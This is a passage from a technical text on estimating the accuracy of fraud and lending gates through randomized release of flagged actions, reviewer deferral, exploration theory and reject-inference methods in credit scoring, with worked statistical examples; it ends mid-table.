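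They then evaluated predictions for people waiting for a liver transplant, using American registry data on 43,190 patients. The outcome was death or becoming too ill to remain on the waiting list within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The model ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant, with a c-index of 0.749, but not much better than chance by their risk with one, with a c-index of 0.561. Livers were not assigned at random, so both c-indexes depend on the registry having recorded why some patients got one and others did not.

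## Which blocked actions should be released, and how many?

Every harmful action that a gate releases for measurement does real harm, so randomized release needs a budget. Manapat imagined a company's risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through. Leaving aside whether such releases are acceptable, the operator has to decide how many flagged actions to release and how to divide the releases among different kinds of action.

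### Drawing and logging a release

Stripe's procedure, as Manapat described it, has five steps for each payment:

1. The predictor scores the payment, which settles what the gate would normally do. A payment that scores 65 is above the threshold of 50, so the gate would block it.
2. The gate looks up the release probability for that score, in this case 20%.
3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
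4. It allows the payment if the number is below 0.20 and blocks it otherwise.
5. It logs the payment's identifier, the score, the release probability, the original decision and the decision it took.

Inverse propensity weighting uses the release probability to calculate each weight. The two decisions show which of the allowed payments were releases. Without them, an analyst couldn't tell whether a payment that scored 65 went through because it was released, because the software failed, or because the customer was on a list of exceptions.

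Some operators will want an absolute limit, such as never releasing a payment above $5,000. The gate should apply the limit before the draw and log a release probability of zero for any payment above it. The accuracy estimates then cover only payments up to $5,000.

Manapat's team made one random draw per checkout session to keep its data independent. This also helps limit harm, because if each attempt had its own 5% chance of release, a thief who tried a card ten times would have a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through.

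### What precision costs

Suppose the gate releases every flagged action with the same small probability p, and k of the released actions turn out to be harmful. Each of the H harmful flagged actions had a chance p of being among them, so k is about pH, with a standard error of √(pH(1 − p)). The estimate of H is k/p, and its standard error as a fraction of H is

√((1 − p) / pH) ≈ 1/√k

An operator who wants to know H to within 10% therefore has to let about 100 harms happen. Getting to within 5% takes 400 harms, and 1% takes 10,000. A higher release rate gives the answer sooner, but the number of harms needed stays almost the same.

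If each fraud costs $100, a budget of $10,000 a month covers 100 frauds. In the running example, 80% of flagged payments are fraudulent, so the gate would reach that limit after releasing about 125 of the 100,000 flagged payments, or one in 800. Manapat's example releases 5,000.

Estimating precision may require releasing fewer harmful actions when harm is common among flagged actions. With the Hájek estimator, the relative standard error of precision is about √((1 − P)/k), where P is the true precision and k is the number of harmful actions released. The table shows the k needed for a relative standard error of 10%.

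| Share of flagged actions that are harmful | Releases needed | Harms among them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 900 | 90 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 100 |

The formula is only approximate for samples as small as 25, but the pattern is reliable. Measuring an accurate predictor causes fewer harms than measuring one that is mostly wrong, and requires far fewer releases. When harms are rare, the measurement causes close to 100 of them, however rare they are.

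Many decisions need less precision than this. An operator may only want to know whether most blocked payments are fraudulent. If 80% of them are, releasing 30 will give an estimate of about 80% with a standard error of 7 percentage points. That is enough to rule out 50%, but it lets about 24 fraudulent payments through.

### When no released action causes harm

Releases can also show that a predictor is raising false alarms, and they may do so without causing any harm. If a share q of flagged actions is harmful, the chance that n randomly released actions are all harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After 300 releases without harm, an operator can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of flagged actions are harmful. In the payments example, this would mean that at least about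 99,000 of the 100,000 blocked payments were legitimate.

One harm among the 300 released actions raises the upper limit on the harm rate to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the gate would have to release 30,000 actions without harm. A limit that low matters for severe harms, because even a 1% chance of emptying a customer's bank account may justify a block.

An operator who fears that the predictor is right can limit the test to one harmful action by releasing flagged actions one at a time and stopping as soon as one causes harm. If most flagged actions are harmful, the test will usually end after one or two releases. If almost none are, it will usually run longer, and each harmless release will lower the upper limit on the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

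This only works if outcomes arrive quickly. Cardholders can take two months to dispute a payment, so a gate that released five payments a day would release 300 before all the disputes over the first day's payments arrived. If 80% were fraudulent, the test would let through 240 frauds. When outcomes are slow, the operator has to limit how many releases are awaiting a result at any one time.

The rule of three also assumes that someone would notice any harm, that the releases are independent, and that each released action had the same probability of release. If the probabilities differ, the rule applies separately to each group of actions with the same probability.

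### Dividing the budget between actions

A flat release rate treats a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent like one that the predictor can barely classify. To do better, let μ be an action's predicted probability of harm, h the severity of that harm (in dollars, for example) and p the release probability that the operator chooses for it. If the analyst uses the doubly robust estimator and the predictions are right, the squared error of the prediction for one action averages μ(1 − μ), and the action's contribution to the variance of H is μ(1 − μ)(1/p − 1). The expected harm from possibly releasing it is pμh. With a total budget C, the problem is to

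minimize Σ μ(1 − μ)/p subject to Σ pμh ≤ C

Introducing a multiplier λ for the budget and setting the derivative with respect to each p to zero gives

−μ(1 − μ)/p² + λμh = 0, so p = √((1 − μ) / λh)

The release probability should therefore be proportional to √((1 − μ)/h). A factor of μ cancels because it increases the information from a release and the expected harm in the same proportion. λ scales the probabilities so that the releases use the whole budget. If the formula gives an action a probability above 1, the operator sets it to 1 and divides the rest of the budget among the other actions.

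The outcome model from the doubly robust example divides the flagged payments into 75,000 with a 98% chance of fraud and 25,000 with a 26% chance, with all fraud equally severe. The formula gives payments in the second group about six times the release probability of those in the first.

| Release rule | Rate at 98% | Rate at 26% | Frauds released | Legitimate payments released | Standard error of H |
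|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5% | 5% | 5% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 345 |
| Formula, same harm | 3.5% | 21.5% | 4,000 | 4,035 | 240 |
| Formula, same precision | 1.8% | 10.9% | 2,035 | 2,050 | 345 |

For the same number of frauds, the formula gives a standard error about 30% lower than the flat rate does. It can also match the flat rate's precision with about half as many frauds, while letting through twice as many legitimate payments.

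The release probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm's severity. A $400 payment should therefore have half the release probability of a $100 payment with the same chance of fraud, but its expected loss is still twice as large. For a harm a million times as severe, the formula divides the release probability by only a thousand, so the expected harm per action is a thousand times greater. The formula minimizes error within a budget but doesn't protect against a catastrophe. An operator who can't accept even one instance of some harm has to exclude actions that could cause it from release, and so can't measure the predictor on them this way.

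### How steeply the release curve should fall

Manapat gave two reasons for making Stripe's release curve fall as the score rises: the company learns most where the model is least certain, and a payment with a score of 100 is almost sure to be an expensive fraud. These reasons agree when the probability of fraud, μ, is at least 50%, but they conflict below that. If the budget limits the number of releases, the best release probability, p, is proportional to √(μ(1 − μ)), which peaks at μ = 50%. If the budget limits total harm, the best p keeps rising as μ falls, because releasing a payment that is unlikely to be fraud adds little expected harm.

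The formula gives a much flatter curve than some of Manapat's figures. As an illustration, he suggested releasing 5% of payments that score 50 and 0.01% of those that score 100, a ratio of 500 to 1. If a score of 50 means a 50% chance of fraud, that ratio is optimal only if a payment scoring 100 has about a two in a million chance of being legitimate. If that chance is 1%, the ratio should be about 7 to 1. Manapat said that Stripe's real curve was much flatter than the one he drew, but he also described unstable estimates that came from payments with a weight of 10,000.

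The best curve also depends on how the analyst will use the data. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator doesn't use predictions, so an action contributes μ(1/p − 1) to its variance. Repeating the derivation with this variance gives p proportional to 1/√h. When all harms are equally severe, this is a flat rate, so Manapat's original 5% rule is best for an analyst who only counts and weights frauds. If the analyst instead calculates precision with the Hájek estimator, as in Manapat's four-row log, the best curve falls as the probability of fraud rises. At 80% precision, a payment certain to be fraudulent should have about a quarter of the release probability of one with a 50% chance of being fraudulent. A very steep curve makes sense only when the analyst combines the releases with predictions that are reliable near 100%.

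### When the predicted probabilities are wrong

The formula needs the true μ, but an operator who knew it would not need to release anything. The operator can use the predictor's own probabilities in place of μ. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the gate logs the release probability it actually used. Errors in the predictor's probabilities make the estimate less precise or the releases more harmful than planned.

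Overconfidence at high scores makes the estimate less precise. Suppose another 10,000 payments have a predicted fraud probability of 99.99%. At the overall level used in the second row of the table, the formula gives a release rate of 0.25%, or about 25 payments. If the prediction is right, the 10,000 payments add about 20 frauds to the standard error of H. If 30% are legitimate, they add about 1,100.

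The operator would probably notice an error that large, since seven or eight of the 25 released payments would be legitimate. A smaller error is harder to detect. If 1% are legitimate, there is a 78% chance that all 25 will be fraudulent, and the calculated error bars will be tiny. By the rule of three, 25 frauds in a row show only that fewer than about 12% of such payments are legitimate, so there could still be more than a thousand wrongly blocked customers among the 10,000.

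If the predictor underestimates harm, the released actions will cause more harm than the budget allows. In the earlier example, the formula sets a release rate of 21.5% for the 25,000 payments with a predicted fraud probability of 26%, which would let through about 1,400 frauds if the prediction were accurate. If 60% of those payments are fraudulent, about 3,200 frauds will get through.

A minimum release probability protects against overconfidence. With a floor of 1%, the gate would release about 100 of the 10,000 highest-scoring payments instead of 25. If 30% of those 10,000 were legitimate, the group's contribution to the standard error would fall from about 1,100 to 550, but about 50 more frauds would go through. To avoid releasing too many harmful actions, the operator can start with a small flat rate and use the outcomes to correct μ before setting the curve. The operator can also lower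 the rate if the running count of observed harms gets too high. The estimate remains valid when the rate changes partway through, as long as the gate logs the probability used for each draw.

### A trial with rejected loan applicants

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports one of the few real examples, a trial with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were rejecting too many people. The lender offered four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. The median loan in the trial was $127, about 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income.

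About 3,000 people applied to eight branches for a first loan between September and November 2004. Loan officers approved 1,405 applications as usual. They rejected 705 applicants as egregious risks, for reasons such as suspected fraud or an extremely poor credit history, and these applicants had no chance of a loan in the trial. The other 787 were marginal rejects. For each of them, the officer received a software message to either approve the loan or keep the rejection. The chance of an "approve" message was 50% for applicants with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse ones.

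Only 53% of the 325 applicants the software chose for approval received a loan. Management had told the officers to follow the software, but branch managers made the final decision, and part of their pay depended on how well loans performed. Of the 462 applicants whose rejection the software confirmed, 2% received a loan.

Of the 172 marginal loans that resulted, borrowers repaid 71.5% in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 ordinary loans. If the harm is failure to repay in full, its rate was 28.5% among the released applicants and 23.6% among those the officers had approved from the start. The officers' judgement of who was a marginal risk therefore predicted this harm only weakly. The sample was too small to estimate the difference precisely. Its p-value was 0.08, and a rough 95% interval runs from a harm rate 2 points lower among the released applicants to one 12 points higher.

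Karlan and Zinman estimated that the lender made a profit of about $32 on each marginal loan, so in this case the releases seem to have paid for themselves. They call the amount speculative because it depends on assumptions about staff costs, but they believe the loans made some profit. Rejected applicants also benefited in ways that a budget counting only defaults would leave out. Six to twelve months later, those whom the software had chosen for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have work than the other marginal rejected applicants and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger at home, although their mental health was somewhat worse.

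The benefits to borrowers may not carry over to other settings. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a later trial in Manila that also used credit scoring to assign loans at random. The results did not generally support the claim that credit raises profits, business scale and household consumption.

The South African trial doesn't reveal how all rejected applicants would have repaid. It excluded 705 of the 1,492. The software picked 325 of the rest at random, which made them a fair sample of the marginal rejects in each score group, but the loan officers then turned down 153 of them and so chose which 172 received loans. About 49 of the 172 failed to repay in full. The rate of harm among the 325 would be 15% if all 153 would have repaid, and 62% if none would have.

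### Sending flagged actions to a reviewer

The lender's software in effect sent some rejected applications back for a second decision. An operator can do this deliberately through randomized deferral, sending each flagged action with a known probability to another decision-maker instead of blocking it automatically. This usually causes less harm than releasing the action directly, because the reviewer can stop obvious frauds, but the outcomes then measure the rate of harm among flagged actions the reviewer allows rather than among all flagged actions.

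Suppose a payment gate sends 2% of its 100,000 flagged payments to a human reviewer. She approves 500 of the 2,000, and 50 of those prove fraudulent, a harm rate of 10%. This rate does not measure the gate's precision, because she approved the payments that looked safest and nobody learns how many of the 1,500 she refused were fraudulent.

The random deferral does show what would happen if she reviewed every flagged payment. She would approve about 25,000, of which 22,500 would be legitimate and 2,500 fraudulent. An operator needs these figures to decide whether to hire reviewers. They also show that the predictor's precision is between 2.5% and 77.5%, because at least 2,500 of the 100,000 flagged payments are fraudulent and at least 22,500 are legitimate. The lower limit is too low to be of much use.

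To find the precision itself, the gate needs a second random draw that releases some of the payments the reviewer refused. If it releases 5% of the 1,500, or 75, and 60 are fraudulent, then about 1,200 of the refused payments were fraudulent. Adding the 50 frauds she approved gives about 1,250 out of 2,000, or 62.5%. Each refused payment had a 2% × 5% chance of being released, or one in 1,000, so each one released has a weight of 1,000. Each payment she approved has a weight of 50. The weights depend on her decision, so the gate has to log it along with both draws.

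*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana et al., 2024) evaluates systems in which a model handles most cases and passes the rest to a human. If both the model's and the human's predictions are available for the deferred cases, the causal effect of deferral on accuracy is the human's accuracy on those cases minus the model's. In a hate-speech dataset, deferring every case to humans raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Deferring only the 10% that the system ranked highest for deferral raised accuracy on those cases by 29.5 points, which raised overall accuracy by about 3 points.

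When the model's predictions for deferred cases are missing, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just above and just below the deferral threshold. This gives the effect of deferral only near the threshold, and many of their estimates on real data were too noisy to distinguish from zero.

Both approaches require the correct answer for every case they compare, and the datasets supplied it. A payment gate lacks the correct answer for any payment that both the predictor and the reviewer would block. Logging both decisions shows how often they disagree but not which was right. Choe and colleagues (2023) estimate how accurate a classifier would have been on cases where it abstained, provided that it abstains partly at random. Palomba and colleagues mention this work but consider random abstention impractical for deferring systems. Randomizing is easier for a payment gate, because its software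 can release some payments at random, but someone then has to accept the resulting harm.

The reviewer's decisions may also depend on how the case is presented to her. Palomba and colleagues cite a study of wildlife photographs in which people's accuracy in classifying the images depended on how a system communicated that it was deferring to them. If the reviewer knows that the predictor flagged a payment, she may refuse it for that reason. The results then describe how she decides when she knows about the flag, and she might decide differently if she were told less.

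### Exploring in order to decide better

Manapat compared randomized release to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, in which a decision-maker gives up some immediate reward to learn something useful for later. A large theoretical literature studies this trade-off when only one of two decisions reveals the outcome. This literature could inform how many actions to release, but its methods are designed to improve decisions, and the best releases for that purpose can differ from the best releases for measuring accuracy.

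The simplest version of this problem is called apple tasting. A learner classifies cases in sequence and gets feedback only when it predicts one of the two labels, just as a person learns whether an apple is bad only by biting it. For a gate, releasing an action corresponds to biting the apple. Theorists judge a learner by its regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in a given set.

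*Apple Tasting* (2023) bounds the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee over T cases, even if no rule in the class is perfect. This regret is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T), where L is the Littlestone dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. L equals the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when the learner sees every outcome and some rule in the class is always right. For a million cases and L = 10, the regret is between about 1,100 and 35,000 mistakes, or 0.1% to 3.5% of cases.

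Regret that grows with √T becomes small relative to the number of cases, since four times as many cases only double it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) places apple tasting in a general theory of learning from incomplete feedback, which sorts problems into trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. Apple tasting is "easy", with regret of order √T. In hopeless problems, regret grows in proportion to T, so the average regret per case doesn't shrink. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the theory to learners that choose the order in which they classify cases. An analyst with a backlog might be able to do this, but a live payment gate can't.

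*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which applicants with identical records can have different outcomes. A lender gains one unit from a repaid loan, loses one from an unpaid loan and gets nothing from a refusal. If the lender's model wrongly accepts a type of applicant, defaults soon correct the mistake, but if it wrongly refuses them, it gets no new data to correct the mistake and keeps refusing them.

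The PLOT algorithm reconsiders some applicants whom the lender's model has refused. It temporarily adds the applicant to the training data with an invented label of "repaid", retrains the model and grants the loan if the new model accepts the applicant. The invented label can change the decision when the lender has seen few similar applicants, but it has little effect after many similar loans have gone unpaid, so the algorithm then refuses the loan.

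Pacchiano and colleagues prove that PLOT's regret grows logarithmically, which is slower than √T. The proof assumes that applicants are independent draws from a fixed population and that no applicant's chance of repaying is close to 50%, so it excludes the borderline cases that are hardest to learn. In experiments on three public datasets, PLOT matched or outperformed the competing methods. Among cases its base model had rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept those that deserved acceptance as those that didn't. The tasks were to predict high incomes, predict successful marketing calls and recognize images of the digit 5, so none involved loans.

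Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, shows how the value of exploring declines. If a lender ignores differences between applicants, the best policy is to lend while the estimated repayment rate is above a threshold that rises as outcomes accumulate. Early on, the lender might accept a group that it expects to repay only 40% of the time, because if the true rate turns out to be high enough, it can profit from lending to every later member of the group. After a thousand loans with 40% repaid, the true rate is unlikely to be much higher than that. When applicants fall into a limited number of types, the best policy applies the same rule to each type separately.

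Under such a policy, the lender may permanently stop lending to a group. Whether this is best depends on how much weight the lender gives to future rewards. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) finds that a lender who maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, without discounting, should always keep some chance of accepting applicants.

### Why good exploration can be poor measurement

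A lender that is exploring only needs to know whether a group is worth lending to, so it can stop once the answer is clear. But to measure precision, a gate has to keep sampling every kind of action it flags, including those it would still block after any plausible outcome. The version of PLOT that Pacchiano and colleagues analyse mathematically makes no random draw. Given the data so far, each applicant's propensity is either zero or one, and the lender never observes outcomes for applicants whom even the optimistic model rejects. Positivity therefore fails for these applicants, and weighting can't estimate how many would have repaid.

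A common alternative, ε-greedy, chooses at random with a small fixed probability ε, regardless of the model's prediction, which keeps every propensity above zero. This suits measurement but worsens the decisions of a learner that already predicts well. Pacchiano and colleagues reduced the method's exploration rate to 0.1% by the end of their experiments because its results were otherwise too poor to plot.

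Exploration can also distort simple averages, because earlier outcomes affect how much data the lender collects. Suppose a group's true repayment rate is 50%, and a lender makes it a second loan only if the first is repaid. Half the time, the first loan fails and the observed rate is 0%. A quarter of the time, only the second fails and the rate is 50%. In the remaining quarter, both are repaid and the rate is 100%. On average, the observed rate is 37.5%, below the true 50%. Weighting avoids this bias if the lender fixes each release probability before seeing that applicant's outcome, logs it and never lets it reach zero.

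An operator can combine the two aims by letting an exploration algorithm set most release probabilities and setting a minimum for all of them. The harm from the minimum doesn't decline over time, as the harm from exploration does. If an operator flags 100,000 payments a month and 80% are fraudulent, a minimum of 0.1% would let through at least 80 frauds a month on average for as long as the operator wanted a current estimate of precision.

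## What can reject inference recover without releasing anything?

Releasing flagged actions costs money or does harm, so lenders have long looked for another way to fill the empty row of the outcome table. Reject inference is a family of methods that use borrowers' repayment records and rejected applicants' application forms to infer how the rejected applicants would have repaid. Here the harm is default, and the blocked actions are the rejected applications.

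Lenders want the missing outcomes so they can train a better scoring model and measure how accurate a model is. The best evidence, from a lender that also approved some loans at random, suggests that reject inference helps little with training but can help a lot with measurement if the lender starts with good guesses about the people it rejected.

### What each method assumes about rejected applicants

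Suppose a lender accepted half of its 2,000 loan applications. It sorts all 2,000 into three bands by a model's predicted chance of default. Some applicants in the high-risk band got loans because loan officers overrode the model.

| Band | Accepted | Defaults among accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 600 | 30 (5%) | 100 |
| Medium risk | 300 | 60 (20%) | 300 |
| High risk | 100 | 40 (40%) | 600 |

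H, the number of rejected applicants who would have defaulted, could be anything from 0 to 1,000. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter, which sets H to 1,000. Hard-cutoff augmentation trains a model on the accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, and labels those whose predicted default risk is above a cutoff as defaulters. With a cutoff of 30%, it labels all 600 rejected applicants in the high-risk band as defaulters. With a cutoff of 50%, it labels no one as a defaulter, even though the model expects 40% of that band to default.

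Parcelling keeps the uncertainty within each band. The lender takes the default rate among a band's accepted applicants, multiplies it by a number reflecting how much riskier it believes the rejected ones to be, and labels that share of them as defaulters at random. If the lender believes they are no riskier, the multiplier is 1 and H is

0.05 × 100 + 0.20 × 300 + 0.40 × 600 = 305

If the lender believes rejected applicants default twice as often as accepted applicants in the same band, the rates become 10%, 40% and 80%, and H is 610. The lender can't tell from its records whether a multiplier of 1 or 2 is more accurate. A multiplier of 1 treats outcomes as missing at random (MAR) within each band. A larger multiplier allows for the possibility that loan officers saw something the records omit, but the lender has to know in advance how much that information mattered.

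Reweighting applies inverse propensity weighting (IPW), using each band's acceptance rate as the estimated propensity. It also gives H = 305 because it makes the same assumption as parcelling with a multiplier of 1.

| Method | H | Precision of rejections | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all as defaulters | 1,000 | 100% | 88% |
| Hard cutoff at 30% | 600 | 60% | 82% |
| Hard cutoff at 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
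| Parcelling, multiplier 1 | 305 | 31% | 70% |
| Parcelling, multiplier 2 | 610 | 61% | 82% |
| Reweighting | 305 | 31% | 70% |

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a reweighted sample still contains only accepted applicants, so it doesn't represent the kinds of people whom the lender always rejects. Reweighting also fails to correct for hidden information. In a simulation of selective medical testing by Schubert and colleagues, weights built only from the model's own input did not stop the model from ranking untested patients the wrong way round.

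### Estimating the influence of hidden information

Selection models try to estimate from the data what parcelling asks the lender to guess. The economist James Heckman published the original version in 1979, and Meng and Schmidt adapted it to yes-or-no outcomes in 1985 as the bivariate probit model. It has two equations:

the lender accepts if a(X) + u > 0

the applicant defaults if b(X) + v > 0

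Here u and v stand for the unrecorded factors that affected the decision and the outcome, respectively. The model assumes they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, MAR holds. If ρ is negative, the people the lender accepted for unrecorded reasons tended to be those who would repay.

Suppose that half of a group of applicants with identical records got loans, and a third of those borrowers defaulted. If ρ is 0, a third of the rejected applicants would also have defaulted; if ρ is −0.5, two thirds would have. Both values fit this group's data perfectly, so the model can estimate ρ only by comparing groups with different acceptance rates. That comparison depends on the assumption that u and v are normal. If they aren't, the estimate of ρ can be wrong with no sign of it in the data.

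Heckman's two-step procedure is easier to combine with other models. The analyst first fits a model of acceptance and computes φ(a)/Φ(a) for each borrower, where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. This quantity, the inverse Mills ratio, is largest for the accepted borrowers who were least likely to be accepted given their records. The analyst then adds it to the default model as a feature, so that the model can account for whether these borrowers turned out better or worse than their records suggested.

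Self-learning labels rejected applicants more cautiously. A model trained on accepted applicants labels only the rejected ones it is most confident about, adds them to the training data, retrains and repeats. This assumes that the model's confidence is justified for people unlike those it learned from. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a variant with several safeguards, building on their earlier *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). The variant first discards the rejected applicants who least resemble accepted ones. A simple logistic regression then labels part of a random 30% sample of the rest, marking the safest-looking 1% as repayers and the riskiest-looking 2% as defaulters. A more powerful model trains on the result, and the process repeats until that model's estimated accuracy stops improving.

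### Why accepted applicants cannot supply the answer

In 1993 Hand and Henley published a paper called *Can reject inference ever work?* and argued that data on accepted applicants cannot by themselves supply the missing information. The argument fits in one equation. Among all applicants with record x, let A be the share that the lender accepted. Their overall default rate is

P(Y = 1 | x) = A × P(Y = 1 | x, accepted) + (1 − A) × P(Y = 1 | x, rejected)

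The lender can measure A and the first default rate, but it has never observed the second. The rejected applications don't help, because they record how many people with record x applied but not whether those people would have repaid.

If the lender decided by x alone, accepted and rejected applicants with the same x would default at the same rate, so the accepted applicants already give the right rate and the rejected ones add no information about it. If the lender also used something else, the rates differ by an amount that can't be estimated from the data. In both cases, any new information about the default rate has to come from an assumption or an outside source. This helps to explain why *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) still called the practical benefit of reject inference questionable.

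Rejected applications still show what kinds of people apply. This helps little in estimating the default rate at a given x, but it helps a great deal in estimating accuracy, because AUROC and precision depend on the mix of applicants the model scores.

Testing any of these methods requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Banasik, Crook and Thomas had such data in 2003, from a lender that had accepted nearly all its applicants, including those it would normally have refused. They could simulate rejections and check the real outcomes. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, the 2003 tests showed that accuracy measured on accepted applicants overstates accuracy in the whole population. Crook and Banasik later found that reweighting helps more when the lender accepts fewer people. Few studies since have had comparable data, and most have judged reject inference by its results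 on accepted applicants, which can't show whether it works for rejected ones.

### Training on inferred outcomes

Kozodoi and colleagues had a suitable sample from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. A loan counted as "bad" if the borrower missed payments for at least three consecutive months. Each application had 2,409 features, from income to how long the applicant took to fill out the form.

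| Group | Applications | Share bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after scoring | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejected after scoring | 18,047 | unknown |
| Accepted at random, without scoring | 1,967 | 66% |

The random sample lets us estimate what share of rejected applicants would have defaulted, which is the precision of Monedo's rejections. Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If accepted applicants defaulted at 39% and all applicants at 66%, the precision must have been between about 73% and 84%. This assumes both default rates are typical of the same period.

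The file contains more than two accepted applications for each rejected one. That can't be the real proportion, because even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would be 58%, well below 66%. An analyst who merged the two groups would therefore be evaluating the model on a population with the wrong proportions of accepted and rejected applicants.

The team trained models with each method and tested them all on the random sample. The last column shows the average default rate among the applicants each model ranked safest, for acceptance rates between 20% and 40%.

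| Training method | AUROC | Default rate if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Label all rejected as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step selection model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Modified self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as bad did worst, as expected given that about a fifth of them would have repaid. Most of the established methods did about as well as ignoring rejected applicants. For parcelling, the team tried multipliers of 1, 2 and 3, and 1 worked best, which means treating rejected applicants as no riskier than accepted ones with the same score. Modified self-learning raised AUROC by 0.018. With fewer than 2,000 test loans, each AUROC has a sampling error of about 0.01, but comparisons between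 models are more reliable than this suggests because all the models were tested on the same applicants.

Bivariate probit did badly partly because it can't handle thousands of features. The two-step version did better by using a more flexible model for defaults, although this breaks the normality assumption that justifies the method. Monedo also approved loans automatically, which left little hidden information for a selection model to find. In the team's simulations, selection models beat self-learning only when staff overrode more than about 20–25% of the scoring model's decisions.

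Another simulation shows why inferring more outcomes doesn't necessarily help. Labelling every rejected applicant made the training data match the applicant population almost perfectly, but many of the labels were wrong, and the resulting models did worse than models trained with labels for only 3–9% of the rejected applicants. Even the best method recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost by training on accepted applicants alone.

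### Evaluating with labels drawn from a prior

Reject inference was far more useful for measuring accuracy. Kozodoi and colleagues use what they call Bayesian evaluation:

1. Combine accepted and rejected applicants from the same period, in the proportions in which the lender accepted and rejected people.
2. Give each rejected applicant a prior probability of default, based on the score from a model that the lender has used before.
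3. Draw a random label for each rejected applicant with that probability. Someone with a prior of 70% becomes a defaulter in about 70% of draws.
4. Compute the accuracy measure as if the drawn labels were real.
5. Repeat and average the results until the average settles.

In the three-band example, priors of 10%, 40% and 80% would give an average precision of 61%, the same as parcelling with a multiplier of 2. The draws aren't needed for precision, since this average is the mean prior among rejected applicants. The draws are useful for measures such as AUROC that depend on comparisons between applicants.

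The team used several methods to estimate how accurate Monedo's model would be, then compared the estimates with the model's measured accuracy on the random sample. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, so smaller is better.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUROC | Error in Brier score | Error in default rate if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
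| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | not available | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

An error of 0.123 is nearly seven times the gain from the best training method. A lender that ignored rejected applicants could easily choose the wrong model or accept too many people. Reweighting was no better overall. The doubly robust estimator was worse because, without releases, it had to extrapolate from accepted applicants.

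Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated that, for an average loan of $375 with half the money lost on default, better training gains $2.97 per loan and using Bayesian evaluation to choose the acceptance rate gains $29.27. The larger amount is hard to reconcile with their statement that the gain is at most 5.67 percentage points per dollar lent, which would be about $21 per loan. Even at $21, the gain from evaluation would be much larger than the gain from training.

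### When the prior and the predictor share an error

Bayesian evaluation can only be as accurate as its prior, which comes from an earlier model that probably learned from much the same borrowers as the model being tested. Suppose both models give 10,000 rejected self-employed applicants an 80% chance of default, but only 40% would default. The drawn labels will contain about 8,000 defaults, so the estimated precision will be 80%. The spread across repeated draws will be less than half a percentage point, because it measures only the randomness of the draws.

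The error can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a new model correctly gives these applicants a 40% chance of default, while the old model gives them 80%. The new model's true Brier score for this group is 0.24, and the old model's is 0.40. But on labels drawn from the faulty prior, the new model scores 0.32 and the old one 0.16, so a lender relying on these scores would keep the worse model.

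*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small businesses in Malaysia, contains a simpler version of this circular reasoning. It scored 264 rejected applicants with a model built on approved ones and treated the results as a reason for more confidence that the model would work for new kinds of applicants. But the scores only show that the model tends to agree with the lender's past decisions. There are no repayment outcomes for any of the 264, so the model and the lender could both be wrong about them.

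Kozodoi and colleagues tested how much a bad prior matters by flipping labels at random and shifting the prior's overall level. Bayesian evaluation still worked better than ignoring rejected applicants, even with severe errors. But random flips are a mild test because they don't favour the model under evaluation. The simulations where the prior was the tested model's own score, calibrated on accepted applicants, are more relevant. In those, the default rate estimated from accepted applicants alone was about 1%, when the true rate was about 21%. Bayesian evaluation cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9.

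The prior did much better at Monedo, but only the random sample could show that. About 1,300 of those 1,967 borrowers defaulted, and by the arithmetic above, roughly 1,000 to 1,150 of them were people Monedo would normally have refused. A lender that copies the method without its own random sample avoids such losses but has to assume its prior is as good as Monedo's.

### Shadow variables

An outside source of information could reveal an error shared by the prior and the predictor. Statisticians have proposed using a shadow variable, a feature that predicts the outcome but doesn't affect acceptance given the outcome and the other features. Such a variable lets them estimate how strongly acceptance depended on the outcome.

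In an invented example with no other features, 1,000 applicants have Z = 1 and 1,000 have Z = 0.

| | Applicants | Accepted, defaulted | Accepted, repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 320 |
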